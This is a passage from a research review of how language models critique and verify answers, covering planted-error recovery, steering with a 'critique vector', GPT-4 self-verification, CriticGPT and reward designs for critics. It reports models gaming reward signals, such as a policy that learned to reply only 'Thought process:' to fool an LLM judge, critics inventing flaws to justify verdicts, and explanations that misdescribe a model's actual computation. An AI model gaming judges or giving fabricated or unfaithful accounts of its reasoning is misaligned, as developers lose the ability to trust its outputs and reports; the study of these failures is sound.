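Phan and colleagues tested these explanations by changing the problems or the text around the error. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems with silent recovery.

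| Model | Original test | Rewritten problems | Question hidden | Reasoning stopped at the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| R1, 8 billion | 55% | 69% | 41% | 67% |
| R1, 14 billion | 77% | 71% | 62% | 78% |
| R1, 32 billion | 74% | 72% | 67% | 80% |

GPT-5 rewrote the problems with new numbers, names and settings, so the models could not have seen the answers. They still recovered about as often as on the original problems, or more often, which is convincing evidence that they were not relying on memory.

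The evidence that the model isn't solving the problem again is much weaker. Phan and colleagues hid the question so that the model had only the faulty reasoning, and silent recovery remained common. But the reasoning still contained the numbers. In the egg problem, it included the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for baking and the price. That was everything the model needed to start over, and its answer went through each step again.

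The other results are also consistent with the models solving the problem afresh. Three of the four models recovered most often when the researchers ended the reasoning right after the error, which left the model to work out the rest in its answer. When the researchers made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", the R1 models' recovery rate fell by 11 to 24 percentage points, apparently because relying more on the earlier reasoning made them repeat its mistake more often.

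Silent recovery is also rare when the mistakes are the model's own. Without planted errors, models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right answer in at most 1.9% of problems. That figure understates how often they recover from a mistake, because most problems had no mistake to repair. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of GSM8K problems and silently repaired about one in nine of these, or 1.9% of all the problems. Its recovery rate for planted errors was still five times as high.

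*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) likewise looked for natural errors that models had corrected without saying so. It found them only in cases where the models had probably seen the problem in training.

Phan and colleagues infer that models use their ability to criticise only when someone plants an error. A simpler explanation is that the planted errors were easy. Any of these models can add 3 and 4, so it can correct a planted error in that sum by redoing it. A model's own mistakes tend to occur where its method fails, and the same method may well fail again. This would also fit Subhnil and colleagues' finding that their probe most often missed failures on problems the model could not solve.

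### The critique vector

To find out whether something inside the model marks a recovery, Phan and colleagues compared two runs on each of 1,000 training questions. Both ended in the right answer, but one had sound reasoning and the other had a planted error. For each run, they averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the final answer. They then calculated

critique vector = average of (run with the error − sound run)

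and could add a multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it was writing, a technique called steering. They also converted the vector into scores for individual words, using the part of the network that normally turns activations into output. Among the highest-scoring words were "Wait" and "however" for the 32-billion R1 model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

Probes almost perfectly separated runs with no mistake from runs where the model recovered from one, with AUROCs of 0.996 or more on both sets of problems. But only the recoveries contained mistakes, so the probes might have learned to recognise faulty text. Phan and colleagues therefore applied them to runs that contained the same kind of error but where the model failed to recover. The probes classed only 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with at least 98.6% of the real ones.

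The probes put 64% to 68% of the failed runs in the recovery class, which suggests that they probably respond to both recovery and faulty text. A probe that responded only to recovery should put almost none of the failed runs in that class, while one that responded only to faulty text should put almost all of them there. Phan and colleagues take the result as evidence that the probes detect recovery, because it is not far from the 50% expected of a random classifier.

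A new probe, trained to separate recoveries from failures when both contained planted errors, reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. The mere presence of an error cannot explain this result. But the activations come from the final answer, where a recovered run contains 3 + 4 = 7 and $18 while a failed run may repeat the planted 6 and the $20. The probe could therefore be picking up the result of the recovery, or the contradiction between the answer and the reasoning, instead of whatever caused the model to recover. A signal right after the planted 6, before the model had written anything else, would be better evidence of detection. Kumaran and colleagues found their error signal at a similar position, just after the answer.

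Phan and colleagues tested whether the vector has an effect by steering models with it. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding the vector also helped models find the first wrong step in solutions they had not written, raising overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points on the ProcessBench test and by 1 to 7 points on the BIG-Bench Mistake test. Subtracting it lowered accuracy for every model on both tests. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" instead had small and inconsistent effects.

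One of these solutions gives 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model rechecked the step, wrote that 9 + 20 = 30, and accepted the result. With steering, it wrote 29 and identified the error.

The effect of steering could come from better detection or from a greater readiness to object. In some cases, notably with Qwen3-4B, steering made models reject more correct solutions, which is consistent with greater readiness. Greater readiness can still raise overall accuracy if a model starts out too lenient. But the models also had to name the wrong step, and readiness to object does not by itself show where the error is.

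The vector may also work by making the model recheck more often, since it promotes words such as "Wait". Adding "Wait" to the text also improved accuracy on the planted errors. Steering brought a further gain, so it probably does more than add rechecking. On problems without planted errors, the gains were mostly small and did not always appear. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model solved one more of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME.

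### Explaining a sum that the model did another way

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not describe what it did. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but this did not match the two paths that Anthropic traced, one of which produced an estimate near 92. Anthropic traced the same conversation in which Claude gave this explanation, so the mismatch did not come from Claude using different methods for differently worded questions.

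If Claude learned to explain sums separately from doing them, as Anthropic suggests, its explanations need not match its calculations. The two sometimes do match, as when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing and Anthropic traced an internal step for the square root of 64. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so Claude may have carried out some of the steps it described in computation the method missed.

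Anthropic's example involved a right answer, but the same split between computation and explanation could occur in a self-critique. Suppose the model had answered 85, the total one gets by forgetting to carry the 1. It could reject 85 as too low from an estimate near 92 alone. If it then wrote "you forgot to carry the 1", it would be giving the usual human explanation for such a mistake rather than describing the estimate that led it to reject the answer.

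## Criticism produced without a check

A model can write "you forgot to carry the 1" under a correct total as easily as under a wrong one. The false objection may come from imitating reviewers, who often write such things about sums, or from a check the model did badly. Looking at what changes the model's verdict helps distinguish the two.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 criticise its own solutions to puzzles that a short program can check. In the Game of 24, the task is to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it is to colour numbered dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. In Blocksworld, the task is to plan how to move blocks into a given arrangement, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

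GPT-4 proposed a solution and then criticised it in response to a separate prompt. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with access to all its earlier attempts and critiques, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced the critic with a program that checks solutions without error. They also had GPT-4 answer the same question 25 times with no feedback, and used the program to pick out a correct answer if there was one.

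| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic | 25 attempts, program picks | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% | 15% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% | 97% | 0.5% |

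In graph colouring, GPT-4 approved 5 of 118 correct solutions and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart. Its overall accuracy was 72%, lower than the 76% it would have scored by rejecting everything. In the Game of 24 and Blocksworld, the verdicts did depend on correctness, with a d′ of about 2. But a critic that accepts one wrong expression in ten is unreliable in a long loop. If its verdicts were independent, it would accept at least one of 15 wrong attempts about 81% of the time.

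GPT-4's critiques of graph colourings cited edges that did not exist, misstated the colours of vertices, and often missed the real conflict. In the Game of 24, some critiques contradicted their own arithmetic. Given only expressions that equal 24, GPT-4 calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it rejected at least 2.5% of the expressions after calculating them correctly.

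Those few cases are hard to explain as weak checking, because the check succeeded but the verdict contradicted it. Bad arithmetic could, however, explain up to seven in eight of the false rejections, since GPT-4 rejected 20.9% of these correct expressions and got the arithmetic wrong on 18.4%.

The invented lines could be imitation, since a reviewer who objects to a colouring names a line joining two dots of the same colour. But *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) describes newer models that invent lines while solving such puzzles themselves. In one version of the task, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly declared 39 puzzles impossible, and in 33 of those cases it would have been right if its invented lines had existed. In those 33 cases, the invented lines probably led to the wrong conclusion rather than being added afterwards to justify it.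 The share varied widely, and for one Grok 3 model it was only 17 of 143.

### Making the model go through each step

A later experiment on the same kind of planning had the opposite result. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside help. A perfect critic would have raised it to 91.5%. They prompted the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, say whether they held, and write out the resulting state.

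On a harder set with up to seven blocks, the researchers removed these instructions piece by piece. The model started at about 56% each time.

| Critique prompt | Success rate after ten rounds of critique |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 79.5% |
| Without the rules of the task | 74.4% |
| Also without the three steps for each action | 64.0% |
| Also without "verify each action" | 57.5% |

The last prompt still told the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step, but the critiques were almost useless. The model also stopped after 3.4 calls per problem instead of 6.1, so it was approving plans more readily. The model was the same throughout, so it must have been able to check plans but mostly failed to unless the prompt spelled out how.

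GPT-4's scores on these puzzles no longer reflect what newer models can do. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them without tools, compared with 234 for the best specialised planning program. It still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the original names and none with the random strings. The test measured planning, not self-critique, but a model cannot write valid plans of several hundred steps without keeping track of which actions are possible. GPT-4 made mistakes about which actions were possible when it critiqued plans.

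### Asking for the fault

How often a model faults correct work depends heavily on what it is asked to produce. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked five models whether a program met its task description. They used three prompts, requesting a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a corrected program.

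With the first prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks. Asking for an explanation raised the rate to 58.5%, and asking for a correction as well raised it to 73.2%. On a second set, MBPP, the rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Some of these rejections may be fair, since a short task description can leave a requirement unclear, but that would apply to all three prompts.

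The longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform the verdict. Only the expectation of having to explain and repair could have changed it. This looks like imitation of human critics, because people who are asked for corrections usually offer some.

The models were still checking to some extent, however. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer faulty ones on HumanEval when the prompt asked for a repair. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished correct programs from faulty ones, hardly moved, from 2.03 to 2.01. The request also changed how readily Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected programs on MBPP, but its d′ was 1.29 both times.

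Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections. Nearly half claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without a testable example. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the model had added itself. Complaints about style were rare.

None of these prompts flatly stated that the program was faulty. The nearest evidence comes from factual questions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports that reasoning models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged when the user's wording most strongly presupposed them. In 57% of the 240 failures the researchers read, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning. About 12% of those failures included made-up evidence, nearly always when the user had demanded evidence. If a user insists that a program contains an error, a model may well make up flaws in the same way.

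How easily a model can defend an objection also seems to affect whether it invents one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics almost never invented objections to correct answers on ARC, a set of pattern puzzles whose worked examples would expose a false rule. They did invent objections on competition programming, and in 65% to 85% of those cases they traced the program's steps and got one wrong. The researchers think the critic constructs the objection through the faulty trace. But an honest attempt to trace the code could go wrong in the same way, so these cases don't show whether the critic is imitating criticism or checking poorly.

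Stronger models also raise false alarms on harder material. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 11 valid and 10 invalid research proofs. Critics based on GPT-5.4 repeatedly reported nonexistent gaps in valid proofs and passed some invalid ones. A system that strictly verified each step caught all 10 invalid proofs and approved eight of the 11 valid ones. Step-by-step instructions had similarly helped Gemini with plans.

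Earlier exchanges can also influence a critic's verdict. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which one critic followed a proof through its revisions and accepted incomplete versions seven times. A critic that had not seen the earlier exchanges rejected all seven.

### Judges that accept a colon

Developers often use a language model to grade another model's answers during training. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the reply, and outputs whether the reply matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed a problem when a training run collapsed. The model in training had begun to reply with only a few words, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding these replies.

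The researchers then tried ten such replies, including a single colon and a blank space, on a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet under 1%. On other questions, even o1 accepted "Thought process:" about one time in ten. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such judges, gives averages of 81% for Llama 3 70B and 6% for o1.

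No human marker would accept a colon as an answer, so these verdicts follow neither *c* nor *r*. The judges probably accept the opening phrases because of a surface cue, since "Let's solve this problem step by step" often comes before a good solution. Zhao and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation. They took 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to a judge's training data. Judges trained this way accepted almost none of the ten replies, which the researchers had kept out of training, and agreed with human markers as well as before.

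More surprisingly, Qwen2.5-72B did much worse than the 7-billion-parameter version, which accepted only 9%. Removing the question from the prompt greatly reduced the problem. Perhaps a large judge solves the question itself and accepts the reply because its own answer matches the reference answer, in which case it would be checking the reference answer instead of the reply.

Judges can also reward the style of longer answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained to score well with a judge that grades each step of the reasoning. When researchers reworded the model's responses, 43% of its score improvement disappeared.

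### "Wait, let me check"

Before they answer, reasoning models often write phrases such as "Wait" and "let me double-check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether these apparent signs of checking are real, using eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems. They located every point in the reasoning where a model reached a possible answer, and treated the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

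Over 90% of the reflections kept the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes reflection look worse than it is, because most first answers were right and needed no correction. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first and reflects four times on each. If it then corrects three of the 20 wrong answers, fewer than 1% of its 400 reflections are corrections, but it has corrected 15% of its mistakes. That rate is still low, and it is as consistent with a weak check as with a habit of reflecting without checking.

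Kang and colleagues found better evidence that models reflect out of habit by training other models on solutions that contain reflection. They built training sets in which solutions were cut off after the first, second and up to the sixth answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on six answers per solution beat those trained on one by about 4 points. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from more successful reflection. The models had learned to reflect at greater length without learning to correct much. This may be because the researchers kept only solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times, so a model that imitated them would mostly learn to confirm answers it had already given.

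Some written checks also seem to have no effect on the answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in one step of a model's reasoning and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, and scored the step by averaging the sizes of the two changes. On a set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi K2.6, a very large model, scored 0.005 or less. Most of these were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. They could get a model to use a check it had ignored, and correct its error, by altering the activations at such steps.

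A reasoning model asked directly for a critique may rarely write an informative one. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to criticise their own answers to competition problems. The 7-billion-parameter model never wrote an informative critique, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 8.5% of cases. Revising their answers raised the models' accuracy by only 1.6 and 0.8 points, respectively.

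The models behind these figures may have had a check but never learned to write a critique on request. Phan and colleagues found that similar models often recover silently from planted errors. Xu and colleagues trained the models on 1,730 examples, many with critiques by a stronger model that knew whether the answer was right. The smaller model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 56.7% to 66.4%, but only to 57.1% when it was trained on the same questions without critiques.

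### Errors in the model's own reply

In 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, noticed that models defended wrong answers with false claims that they could recognise as false when asked separately. GPT-4 identified 87% of its own mistakes this way. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, turned the observation into a controlled test. Tsui placed the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The measure is

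blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 15% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%.

This is close to an ideal test of the two accounts because the error and *c* are the same in both conditions, and only the text a person would be expected to write next differs. People often correct someone else's mistake, but a writer who has just stated an answer usually continues from it. The models followed this pattern, although they had what they needed to correct the error.

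Tsui's explanation comes close to critic imitation, since a model trained on polished answers learns to imitate writers who never need to correct themselves. Much of the data used for fine-tuning consists of such answers. In several standard collections, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

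To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 texts written by reasoning models, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Less than 2% of the text was about mathematics, but most of the test problems were, so the training probably taught the model when to correct itself rather than how to do mathematics. Without any training, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89% across the 14 models. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

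The blind spot is therefore evidence that imitation can determine whether a model starts to criticise, even when the model is already able to find the error. It may matter less for errors that models make on their own. When Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The design also can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears, because a user's error always comes before a new reply and the model's own error comes in the middle of one.

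### Whether "Wait" follows a real error

Two lines of work suggest that reflection phrases are more than a style. If they were only a style, they should appear about as often after sound steps as after mistakes.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. They had the original model read the reasoning model's text and recorded the original model's activations shortly before each point where the text changed course. The average difference between these activations and those at other points gave them a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but adding it to the original model's activations did not. The direction did not directly raise the probability of those words. Fine-tuning had apparently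 connected the phrases to something the original model already represented.

The direction need not represent an error. It was active in many places where the model did not change course, and sometimes inactive where it did. It could represent uncertainty, or a prediction that the writer is about to try something else. A model that imitates people would also need to make that prediction. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model, and they think the direction is one of several triggers for changing course.

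*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested directly whether the word "wait" is connected with errors. Researchers gave versions of the OLMo 3 model pieces of reasoning with and without a planted error, and counted how often "wait" appeared within two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of false alarms, where "wait" followed sound reasoning, from 19.9% to 25.4%. But d′, which measures how well the word distinguished flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, also rose, from 0.77 to 1.29. These figures imply that "wait" followed just under half of the planted errors before the training and nearly three-quarters afterwards. The researchers had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors, but the connection grew stronger.

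They also inserted "Wait," after correct steps. Models judging the text classified this as pushing the model towards revising, but the numbers changed no more often than after a neutral "Next,". The model seems to have written as if it were revising and then kept the right value. In Tsui's experiments, the same word after a wrong answer often led to a correction. The two studies used different models, but if one model did both, its "Wait" would start a check whose result depends on whether the step was correct.

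## Critics trained on human reviews and critics trained on outcomes

In the OLMo 3 experiments, reinforcement learning made "wait" follow real errors more reliably. Developers can also train critics directly, and what a critic learns depends on which critiques the training rewards. Suppose a critic rejects the total 1,505,629 on the grounds that the tens digit should be 3. The total is wrong, but its tens digit is right. Several common training signals could still give this critique the maximum reward.

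| Training signal | What earns full marks | How a critic can earn them without finding the error |
|---|---|---|
| Copying human critiques | the words a reviewer wrote | learn which complaints reviewers usually make |
| Human preference | the critique that raters like best | make plausible claims that raters don't check |
| Right verdict | the verdict in the answer key | guess or follow a surface cue, then invent a flaw |
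| Right revision | a correct answer after the critique | get the other model to try again |
| Honest self-report | a report that a judge accepts | admit to whatever the judge expects |

OpenAI trained its 2022 critics by copying, which by the bit-counting argument favours imitation once reviewers make enough predictable mistakes.

### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

OpenAI's next critic learned from ratings. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code:

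1. Paid reviewers took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described it as if they had caught it in a review. They were asked to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries.
2. The same reviewers ranked several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug.
3. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

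Unlike an ordinary reviewer, someone who has planted a bug knows at least one thing that is wrong with the code. The ratings therefore carried some information about *c*, the actual correctness of the code. This seems to have mattered a great deal, since critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code did far worse on both planted and natural bugs in tests graded by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that these critics' reward model was worse, because raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to look for.

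CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than paid reviewers did, and so did ChatGPT without the special training. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the reviewers' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. A model that only imitated these reviewers would have missed most of the bugs they missed. CriticGPT could still have been predicting what the person who planted the bug would want to read, but to do that on new code, it would have to find the bug.

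The models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and picking the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

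A larger bonus led CriticGPT to report more real bugs and more false ones. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

Preference ratings probably leave room for invented claims because the rater knows about one bug but may not be able to check every other claim. McAleese and colleagues warn that raters may struggle with obscure ones. OpenAI later said that CriticGPT influenced its deployed code reviewer but was itself unsuitable for deployment. The newer reviewer uses GPT-5.1-Codex, which found more real bugs than GPT-5 and reported fewer false ones. It also had access to the whole code repository, so not all of the improvement comes from the model's better judgment.

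### A right score for an invented flaw

When an answer key exists, developers can reward the verdict and leave human taste out of it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first tried this with a model that marks mathematical proofs. Experts gave each proof a score *s* of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The verifier wrote an analysis ending in its own score *s*′, and earned

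*R*_format × *R*_score, where *R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

*R*_format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that always gave 0.5 would always earn at least half marks. More seriously, the reward depends only on the score. If a proof fails at its third step and the verifier gives it 0 because of an imaginary mistake in the fifth, the verifier earns full marks.

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It judges whether the flaws in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. The reward became

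*R*_V = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta

where *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms are multiplied, a right score supported by an invented flaw now earns little or nothing. On proofs kept out of training, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores were as accurate as before. A test of verdicts alone would have shown no improvement.

The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Still, the meta-verifier's task is easier than the verifier's, because checking a reported flaw takes less work than searching a whole proof for one.

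Shao and colleagues used the same idea to replace human labels. They generated many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any flaws reported. If enough analyses agreed on the lowest score and survived the check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, it received a score of 1. This procedure produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks found that they agreed well with experts' judgments. But it would label a proof as correct if every analysis missed the same gap, and the next verifier would then learn to miss that gap too.

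The team also trained the model that writes proofs to criticise its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward was

*R* = *R*_format × (0.76 *R*_Y + 0.24 *R*_Z)

where *R*_Y is the proof's score and *R*_Z is *R*_score × *R*_meta for the self-critique. A worthless proof earns nothing if the model calls it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the model correctly explains what is wrong. A perfect proof earns 1 if the model also recognises it as perfect.

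The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. It could typically identify the real flaws in its own proofs on competition problems it didn't fully solve. This is fairly strong evidence of checking, because it is hard to find the actual gap in a new proof by recalling reviewers' usual complaints.

### When no answer key can settle the reasons

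The loophole is probably wider for verdicts on which of two chatbot replies is better, since a guess is right half the time. *R-Align* (2026) measured how often a right verdict came with unsound reasons. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on one set of human preferences from 74.1% to 75.5%. Among its right verdicts, the share with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The share of all cases in which both the verdict and the reasons were right therefore fell:

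before: 0.741 × (1 − 0.400) ≈ 44.5%

after: 0.755 × (1 − 0.469) ≈ 40.1%

When the training also penalised unsound reasons, this share rose to 54.0%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found the same mismatch between verdicts and critiques in preference tasks, but rarely found correct answers with invalid reasoning in mathematics problems. A mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one. Judging a mathematical proof is different from solving a problem because the verdict has only a few possible values, which is why Shao and colleagues found the loophole in mathematics too.

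For preference tasks, the paper counted a critique as sound if it resembled what a person had written. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) builds a similar standard into training, with a reward that requires both the right verdict and reasons that match human ones. This rules out many arbitrary explanations, but it also withholds reward from valid objections that no reviewer thought of. The meta-verifier for proofs could check whether a flaw exists, but for preferences there may be no standard except what people say. Ruling out arbitrary explanations then means training critics to imitate people again.

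### Rewarding critiques that lead to a right answer

Another approach is to judge a critique by its effect. One model, the actor, answers a question. A critic comments, the actor revises, and a program checks the new answer against the correct one. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding the critic only for correct revisions worked poorly. The critic learned to approve or object too often, depending on the exact reward.

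For example, suppose 60 of 100 answers are right at first. When the critic objects, the actor spoils 30% of the right answers and fixes 25% of the wrong ones. When the critic approves, the actor leaves the answer unchanged.

| Reward | Critic approves everything | Critic objects to everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any right final answer | 60 | 42 + 10 = 52 |
| 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right | 12 | 8.4 + 10 = 18.4 |

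The first reward favours approving everything and the second favours objecting to everything, and a critic can do either without reading the answer. Xi and colleagues tried both rewards and a third that measured improvement. In each case, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns

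reward for a right revision + 0.2 × reward for a right verdict

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that came out of the first stage. The actor stays fixed throughout. The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems, for critics built on two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Critic | Right after revision, 3B | Right verdicts, 3B | Right after revision, 7B | Right verdicts, 7B |
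|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Copies example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Rewarded for revisions only | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Two-stage training | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Only 36.9% of the smaller actor's first answers were correct, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 63.1% of the time. The critic that copied examples was barely more accurate than that, but the actor's accuracy still rose by more than 7 points. A second attempt evidently helps even when the critic judges poorly, so a correct revision is weak evidence that the critique found the error. The critic that wrote "the tens digit should be 3" could also earn this reward if its objection led the actor to redo the whole sum.

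The two-stage critic's verdicts are better evidence because they were about 20 points more accurate than rejecting everything would be. They also depended on continued reward. When the researchers removed the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage, verdict accuracy ended at 77.7%, slightly below the 78.7% it had reached after the first stage.

### RealCritic

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on the same principle. It has the model write a critique and a corrected solution, and scores the corrected answer. An earlier benchmark scored only the critique's verdict. When Tang, Li and colleagues had people assess critiques from that benchmark, 81.3% had the right verdict, but 26.0% of all the critiques had the right verdict and poor criticism, so nearly a third of those the benchmark counted as good were poor.

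A model can pass this test by ignoring the solution it was given and solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and screened the results to discourage this. As with silent recovery, a model may still give the right correction without checking the original solution.

The benchmark covers eight sets of mathematics and science questions. After criticising their own answers, five of the six models tested were less accurate, by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points on average. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 58.6% to 54.1%. Only OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved, from 59.3% to 62.6%.

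Even o1-mini's gain is doubtful evidence of checking, because it came from two sets on which the model's first answers were strangely poor. On ARC, a set of school science questions, o1-mini first scored 68.1%, while every other model scored over 86%. On a set of college mathematics questions, it first scored 20.1%, about half what the others scored. Without these two sets, its scores fell by 2.9 points on average. Perhaps many of its first answers were correct but in a form that the grader didn't accept, and writing them out again fixed the format. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

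### Critiques written with a solution at hand

Much the same team, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B on critiques that it had written itself, a method they call SCRIT. Left to itself, the model tended to approve wrong solutions. SCRIT gives it an advantage while it writes the training examples:

1. The model receives a problem, a solution to criticise, and a different solution that reached the right answer.
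2. It analyses the correct solution, then goes through the other one step by step, stops at the first error, and writes a correction.
3. The same model checks the correction without seeing the reference solution. About half of the 665,000 critiques passed this step.
4. Training on 170,000 of the surviving critiques teaches the model to produce them from the problem and the criticised solution alone.

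This is imitation of a critic who knew the answer. Predicting what that critic would say takes some checking, as with the program that wrote critiques of sums, unless the model just learns which steps tend to be wrong.

The third step removes critiques that approve every line and then correctly reject the final answer only because it differs from the reference. When the researchers skipped this step in a smaller experiment, the score for locating the first error fell from 40.2 to 37.2.

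| Test | Before SCRIT | After SCRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting wrong solutions | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Correcting an even mix of right and wrong ones | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| Correcting its own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Finding the first error and correcting it (F1) | 37.8 | 45.0 |

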